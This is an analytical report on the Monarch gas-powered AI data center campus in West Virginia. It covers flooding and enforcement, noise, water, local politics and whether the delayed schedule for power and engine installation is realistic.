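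By July 14, the department had issued a unilateral enforcement order, which did not need the company's agreement. The order required Nscale's subsidiary to repair and strengthen the failed controls immediately, add others where needed and prevent similar releases.

The order also stopped earthmoving in a separate drainage area, where the company had started work before installing the required sediment controls. This violation is harder to excuse than the overflow because the company chose when to start digging, while an unusually heavy storm can overwhelm even a barrier installed on time. Work in that area could resume only after the department verified that it complied with the permit, but the rest of the project could continue.

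Nscale's subsidiary told the department that it was working with affected homeowners to clean up and repair damage from the flood and sediment at no cost to them. Crews were also completing an earth berm to prevent more flooding. The Frames say heavy machinery, including the machines building the berm, shook their house enough to damage its foundation. The department describes the repair offer as covering flood and sediment damage and doesn't mention vibration. An engineer could help determine the cause by comparing the foundation with earlier photographs or inspection records.

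The department said it would keep inspecting the site and might take further action if it found more violations. Later reports by West Virginia Public Broadcasting and Coyne do not mention a fine, another violation or a lawsuit over the floods. Coyne writes that several neighbors' homes flooded, while the department refers more broadly to residential properties.

About 60 percent of the neighborhood's homeowners have agreed to sell to the developers. The Frames want to stay, and Marsha Frame called the development "the death of our dream". A buyout can be fair to someone who wants to leave, but it does little for people who want to stay as their neighbors leave.

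### Noise, dust and water

Residents near the site lived with months of construction noise in 2026, and earthmoving raises dust in dry weather. Both should ease as crews finish the ground work, but the engines would make noise day and night for as long as the campus operates.

A rough calculation suggests that the engines will need good soundproofing. Suppose each set has an ordinary sound-reducing enclosure and produces 75 decibels at 7 meters, a typical rating. Running 864 of them together adds 29 decibels, because the scale is logarithmic. If all the engines were 1 kilometer from a house, distance would take away 43, leaving

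75 + 29 − 43 = 61 decibels,

about as loud as conversation, all night. An old EPA guideline for homes works out to about 49 decibels for a constant noise. The ground, the air and the campus buildings would absorb some of the sound, and heavier silencers or engine halls with thick walls could remove much more. Nscale can probably meet the guideline at most homes if it designs the plant for that, but the county can't set a noise limit to make it do so.

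Noise readings at the nearest homes before and after the engines start would show whether the design works. Low-frequency sound needs its own measurements, because it passes through walls easily and the standard decibel scale for environmental noise gives it little weight.

Water use depends mainly on how Nscale cools the computers. If it removed all the heat from 1.38 GW of computing by evaporating water, it would use about 13 million gallons a day. The Ohio River could easily supply that much, but a small public water system could not. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks, which Nscale planned to use for Microsoft, can be cooled with water as warm as 45°C (113°F). At that temperature, outdoor radiators can remove the heat in nearly any West Virginia weather while evaporating little or no water.

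### Supporters and opponents

Opponents of Monarch have formed a group called Mason United. Coyne reports that the group is concerned about the project's environmental effects, especially after the floods. Government Technology describes protests and legal challenges over data center projects in Mason, Mingo and Tucker counties about a year after House Bill 2014 passed.

Kevin Queen, who lives up the road from the Frames, has tried to organize resistance and told West Virginia Public Broadcasting that residents had no real voice. He thinks politicians supported the project because they relied on the companies' revenue figures. The state treasurer's office calculated the October estimate, which partly addresses that complaint, but the investment totals still come from the developers.

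Governor Patrick Morrisey, Treasurer Pack and Chris Morris, who directs the state's Data Economy Office, have promoted the benefits of data centers. Morris argues that a single set of state rules gives developers predictability, and says the law created a liaison to hear local concerns. According to Mountain Media, he described a meeting with project leaders, vocal opponents and undecided residents that lasted a couple of hours, and said everyone had learned a lot.

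Morris has also shown legislators a list of claims about data centers that the office considers myths. Two of these claims are false in Monarch's case: the project is not exempt from environmental regulation, as the July order shows, and the state would not receive all of its tax revenue. But there is an exemption from local rules, and that is what many opponents object to.

Meadows argues that data center taxes could help some counties avoid school closures like those proposed in Kanawha County, where the superintendent had called for closing six elementary schools the day before the column appeared. Mason County's levy vote is weak evidence of support for Monarch, though. Voters were renewing an existing school tax, and opponents of the campus had good reason to vote yes, since rejecting the levy would have cost the schools money without stopping construction.

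The disagreement is partly about who benefits and who is harmed. Tax revenue would reach every school in the county, while the flooding and noise mostly affect the nearest households. The county government could spend part of its new revenue on drainage, noise monitoring or help for those neighbors, but House Bill 2014 does not require it to.

Democrats, who hold less than a tenth of the seats in the Legislature, say restoring local control will be a priority in the next session. Some Republicans also want to change the law. Monarch would already be under construction when any new local powers took effect, so lawmakers would have to decide whether those powers applied to projects the state had already certified.

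## Will power flow in 2026 and reach 2 gigawatts in 2027?

Power will almost certainly not flow in 2026 or reach 2 gigawatts in 2027. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Monarch's main engines still have no final air permit, and nobody has publicly reported an engine arriving at the site. In March, Nscale moved its target date for 2 GW from 2027 to the first half of 2028. The campus's first computers could still start in late 2027, but only if the permit comes early that year and construction goes well.

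### How the dates moved

| Date of statement | First power or computing | 2 GW of generation | 8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, AIP and Caterpillar | Power in 2026 | 2027 | No date |
| March 2026, Nscale | Computing from late 2027 | First half of 2028 | 2031 |
| June 2026, Nscale's web page | No date | First phase by early 2028 | No date |
| August 2026, Anthropic contract | Computing from late 2027 | No date | No date |
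| November 2026, Nscale's web page | No date | No date | No date |

*Nscale acquires 8GW Monarch Compute Campus* (2026), from the data center trade publication DCD, describes the 2031 date as more a hope than a schedule. Days before the sale, DCD still expected the first 2 GW by 2027, so the date changed around the time the campus was sold.

Nscale mostly promises computing rather than the electricity AIP promised, and it has never given a new date for first power. The computers need electricity, so a late 2027 start for computing implies first power by then, about a year later than AIP said. The date for 2 GW slipped less, by about six months if AIP meant the end of 2027.

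Cleanview writes that Nscale expected the data center to be operational in January 2027, which fits what Daniel Shapiro told a local newspaper in April. But Nscale had announced the late 2027 date a month before that interview, so Shapiro may have been thinking of AIP's old plan or of a small first installation. By August the later date had replaced the earlier one, and the Norwegian report *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) also gave the end of 2027.

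In June, Nscale's web page said the company was targeting delivery of the first phase by early 2028. The November version omits the date and describes the first phase only as "currently under construction". The deletion is only weak evidence of another delay, because companies often remove dates from marketing pages shortly before selling shares, since investors can sue over promises that turn out wrong.

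In its March announcement, Nscale did not mention the earlier dates or explain why they changed. Two problems with the January schedule probably account for much of the change.

The first is the air permit. On January 28, AIP promised power in 2026, but the permit application for the engines was not filed until April 20, and federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a plant this size. Meeting the 2026 date would have required the state to decide unusually fast and the developer to then build just as fast. The January announcement gave no amount for first power, so a few engines would have been enough to keep the promise, but even those would have needed a permit.

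The other problem is that an off-grid plant is useful only when someone on the site needs electricity, and AIP had announced no customer in January. Engines running in December 2026 could have powered little besides construction equipment. Nscale's later dates make more sense because they follow the arrival of the computers.

Measured AI describes the power expected in 2026 as coming from the batteries. Batteries alone could not fulfill the promise, because they only store electricity and something else on the site would have to charge them.

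### What has happened on the site?

The power plant site was the most advanced part of the project in the spring. Measured AI found a permit, issued in March, for the 80.8-acre "Power Generation Pad South". Site preparation started in April. On May 5 a state inspector recorded "large dust clouds" there, after neighbors complained about dust and flooding.

Cleanview checked satellite images and found cleared land, but no data center buildings or generating equipment under construction. The images were taken no later than the summer, and work continued afterward except in one drainage area, where the state stopped earthmoving in July.

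The latest account from someone working on the site is from September 20, when Nscale's site manager, Jason Bechtle, told Jenkins that civil work (grading, drainage, roads and the like) was continuing and that the project was "nearing the point where we'll be going vertical", meaning putting up buildings. Bechtle said everything was going well, though a site manager has reason to say so. His description indicates that Nscale had not started putting up the data center buildings eight months after the Caterpillar order, in the month when the first engines were due.

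Some of the land was still uncleared in October. *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle* (Cole, 2026) describes a grove of American chestnuts covering a little over an acre at a former state tree nursery inside the planned campus. A reader wrote to Cole that the trees could be destroyed after November 1, and posts on social media claimed that bulldozers were lined up. A grove that small would hardly affect the schedule for the first phase, though it has given opponents a cause.

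On December 1, Meadows, a commentator rather than an inspector, still called the 864-engine plant "proposed", which is consistent with the permit's status.

There is good evidence of land clearing, earthwork and an approved pad for the power plant. Nscale said that building work was about to start in September, and later said that the first phase is under construction. There is no public evidence of engine foundations, engine deliveries, testing or power.

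A lack of reports is better evidence that the engines aren't producing power than that they haven't been delivered. Nscale could be storing engines on the site, or Boyd CAT could be holding them in a yard, and neither company has to announce each batch. Running the engines would be much harder to hide because neighbors are already watching the site and state inspectors are visiting it.

### From delivery to power

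Two gigawatts is 800 engines of 2.5 MW each. Spread evenly over the twelve months from September 2026 to August 2027, they would come to 67 a month, or about three every working day. All 864 engines would come to 72 a month, the number in one wing.

If deliveries were spread evenly, 200 engines would have arrived by the end of November. But the companies published only the first and last months of the schedule, and Caterpillar may have planned to deliver only a few at first and then speed up. The January schedule was for G3516 sets, while the permit files list G3520Ks. If Nscale changed the order, the delivery dates may have changed too.

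An engine on the site is still a long way from supplying power. The table shows what has to be finished first.

| Step | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|
| Final air permit | Preliminary finding in the plant's favor, no permit reported |
| Prepared ground | Pad approved in March, earthwork continuing in September |
| Foundations and engine halls | No report of work starting |
| Engines and exhaust treatment | First engines due in September, no report of arrival |
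| Gas pipeline | Due by the end of 2026, no report of completion |
| Gas pressure stations | No report of work starting |
| Switchgear, transformers and batteries | No report of delivery |
| Computer halls | Building work about to start in September |

Each wing needs eight halls of nine engines each. Measured AI reports that three stations will lower the pressure of the pipeline gas to under 150 pounds per square inch before it reaches the engines. Each engine also needs its own exhaust treatment and stack.

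The installed equipment must then be commissioned, or tested to make sure it works as a plant. Technicians normally start each engine alone and run it against a load bank, a large set of electric heaters that simulates customer demand. They then connect engines in groups and check that they share the load. Finally, they shut down an engine abruptly or suddenly remove demand to see whether the other engines and the batteries hold the frequency steady. Testing one engine may take a few days, but testing 72 together takes longer, particularly the first time. An off-grid plant also has no outside supply to fall back on if a test goes badly.

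Nscale can build the computer halls while Hope Gas lays pipe and Caterpillar ships engines. By December, the air permit had become a tighter constraint than engine deliveries, because Nscale needs it before it can pour the engine foundations and then build the engine halls. Measured AI, writing before Microsoft withdrew, treated the deliveries as the real schedule for first power, which was reasonable in the spring. If Caterpillar has kept to its schedule, engines are piling up faster than Nscale can use them.

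When the first engines can start depends heavily on when the state issues the permit. Suppose Nscale needs six months after getting the permit to pour foundations, put up the first engine halls, install the equipment and start the first engines, which would be quick. In the first row below, the state takes three months to go from preliminary finding to permit, as it did for the wood-burning plant that Fidelis proposed next door. The second row assumes that the state takes a full year from a complete application, and that the application was complete about a month after Nscale's subsidiary filed it.

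| Permit issued | First engines run | Engines a month for 2 GW by end of 2027 | Engines a month for 2 GW by end of June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2027 | Start of September 2027 | 200 | 80 |
| End of May 2027 | Start of December 2027 | 800 | 114 |

Even with the earlier permit, reaching 2 GW in 2027 would mean bringing nearly ten engines into service every working day for four months, which isn't realistic. Several crews working on different wings could conceivably bring 80 a month into service, or about four each working day, which is only a little faster than the planned delivery rate.

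The late 2027 date for Anthropic's computers is easier to meet because Nscale can start up the H-shaped buildings one wing at a time, as Measured AI points out. In the first case, at 80 engines a month, the first wing's 72 engines would be ready before the end of September and all 288 for Anthropic's building by about December 20. In the second case, the first wing would be ready in December at the earliest and the rest of the building in 2028.

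The computer halls might then be the slower part. Each of the three buildings has about 1.7 million square feet. The campus Crusoe built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, broke ground in June 2024 and had its first two buildings running about 15 months later, which was considered very fast. If Nscale started its first building in October 2026 and matched that pace, it would finish around January 2028, though one wing could be ready sooner.

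Financing could also slow the project. According to Rijo, the work for Anthropic still lacked committed financing as of mid-November. Nscale also has little reason to hurry with the other two buildings, which had no announced customers in October, since it would make no sense to install and maintain 576 engines for empty halls. For that reason alone, 2 GW by mid-2028 looks optimistic, and the end of 2028 or later seems more likely unless Nscale signs customers for those buildings soon.

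### Can Caterpillar make the engines in time?

Caterpillar probably won't delay Monarch, at least in the first phase. The company is making more engines than before, and AIP ordered early. But Caterpillar is receiving orders much faster than it is filling them.

Caterpillar's backlog nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its quarterly sales and revenue grew by less than a fifth. Owens (2026), in *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*, reports a backlog of $78 billion. A year earlier it was $39.8 billion, according to Construction Dive, which attributed that quarter's growth largely to data centers. Quarterly sales and revenue rose from $17.6 billion to a record $20.7 billion over the same year.

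At the current rate of sales, the backlog amounts to a little over 11 months of work. But it covers everything Caterpillar makes, including mining trucks and bulldozers, and some customers want delivery years from now, so the wait for any one product can differ widely from that average. Morningstar's *Caterpillar Earnings* reports that the company is already taking orders into 2029 and 2030. Anyone ordering 2 GW of engines today would probably wait much longer than the 8 to 19 months AIP was promised.

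According to the same analysis, Caterpillar has reopened a closed marine engine plant to meet demand, which is faster than building a new one. Industrial Info Resources' *Caterpillar Rides U.S. Demand for Data Centers, Mines* counts nearly $2 billion of active and proposed Caterpillar projects. A proposed factory won't help Monarch, whose last engines are due in August 2027, so most of that spending will benefit later customers.

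Other data center developers want the same engines. In August 2025, five months before AIP's order, Joule Capital Partners agreed to use Caterpillar generator sets at a campus in Utah. Stocktwits' *Caterpillar Sees Strong Growth In Energy Segment Fueled By AI Infrastructure Demand* gives the project's size as 4 GW and the model as the G3520K, the same one listed in Monarch's permit files. If all 4 GW is electricity, Joule will need about 1,600 engines, twice AIP's order. The Utah plant will also use the engines' waste heat to help cool the computers, which makes it more efficient but harder to build.

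Asked about this kind of demand in late 2025, chief executive Joseph Creed said Caterpillar was "able to meet the orders" and was monitoring lead times, according to Barchart's *Caterpillar's Q3 Earnings Call*. He said this before AIP ordered and the backlog doubled, and it is about what one would expect a chief executive to tell analysts. On-time delivery of hundreds of engines to a large data center would be better evidence, but neither Joule nor Monarch has reported that yet.

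Caterpillar's full order book could also hurt Nscale if the permit is late. If Nscale asks Caterpillar to hold back some engines, Caterpillar should easily find another buyer, and Nscale might then have to wait for a new place in the queue. Taking the engines on time avoids that risk, but Nscale would be paying for machines that sit idle. Neither Nscale's choice nor the terms that would decide who bears the cost are public.

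### Have other data centers done this?

Several data centers have run on their own gas plants, and some started very quickly. None of the examples here has anywhere near 864 engines, and the fast ones are poor models for Monarch because their owners did not wait for permits.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best-known case. It had gas turbines running at its first Colossus site in Memphis within months of announcing the project in 2024, and had up to 35 there by the following spring, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. Local regulators issued a permit only in July 2025, for 15 turbines and 247 MW. The company had maintained that temporary machines didn't need one. Cole writes that its second site, Colossus 2, also bypasses the local grid and runs its own turbines.

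A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, owned by DataOne, is a closer match in equipment. Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*, reports that a drone revealed 62 gas generators there without permits. One of Monarch's wings has 72, so the Vineland case suggests that a developer can get a group of about that size onto a site. It is little evidence of how long Nscale would take to do so legally, or of how well the machines work together.

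A fine of $1.1 million would not deter Nscale. Anthropic's contract is worth about $850,000 an hour once all the computers are running, so the fine would equal about 80 minutes of revenue. An order to shut down the engines would cost far more. Nscale could also hardly install hundreds of engines unnoticed, because its subsidiary has applied openly for a permit and the state already inspects the site.

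| Site | Onsite plant | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus, Memphis | Up to 35 turbines, about 420 MW | Running within months in 2024, permit in July 2025 |
| DataOne, Vineland | 62 gas generators | Installed by September 2026 without permits |
| ERock customer, Texas | 486 MW of generators | Supply agreement reported December 2026, not yet running |
| Joule, Utah | 4 GW of Caterpillar sets | Agreement announced August 2025, no start reported |
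| Monarch, first phase | 864 engines, 2.16 GW | Ordered January 2026, no permit or start reported |

*ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) describes a Houston company's agreement to deliver and install its generators. The Texas plant, which gives an idea of what the industry considers large, would be less than a quarter the size of Monarch's first phase.

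Most of these cases have no public target date, so they help little in judging punctuality. At Abilene, Crusoe planned to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025, and they were running by September, close to schedule. Abilene is a good guide to how fast a builder can put up computer halls, but it tells us little about starting an isolated plant because it has a grid connection as well as its own gas turbines.

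Nscale's record is short and not very encouraging. Wikiwand, which republishes Wikipedia articles, quotes *The Times* as saying that Nscale's first self-built data center, at Loughton in Essex, had slipped from late 2026 to early 2027. This is probably the Essex site that Microsoft later left because of the wait for grid power. Monarch can't fail because of a wait for grid power. Stu Pann, a senior adviser to the company, told The Information that the generators were "small and fast to deploy" and already in use around the world.

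Pann is right about one generator and probably about one wing. The generators are standard products, and a crew that has installed 72 of them should install the next 72 faster. If the first wing works, the builders can largely copy it for the other eleven.

The hard part is building twelve wings at nearly the same time. A 573 MW plant in Jordan that opened in the mid-2010s with 38 big engines held the record as the world's largest piston-engine power station. Monarch's first phase would produce nearly four times as much power with 23 times as many engines, each with its own catalysts, controls and connections to finish and test. Past projects make a working first wing by early 2028 believable, but they offer no precedent for building all 864 engines in the roughly ten months that Nscale's mid-2028 target would leave.
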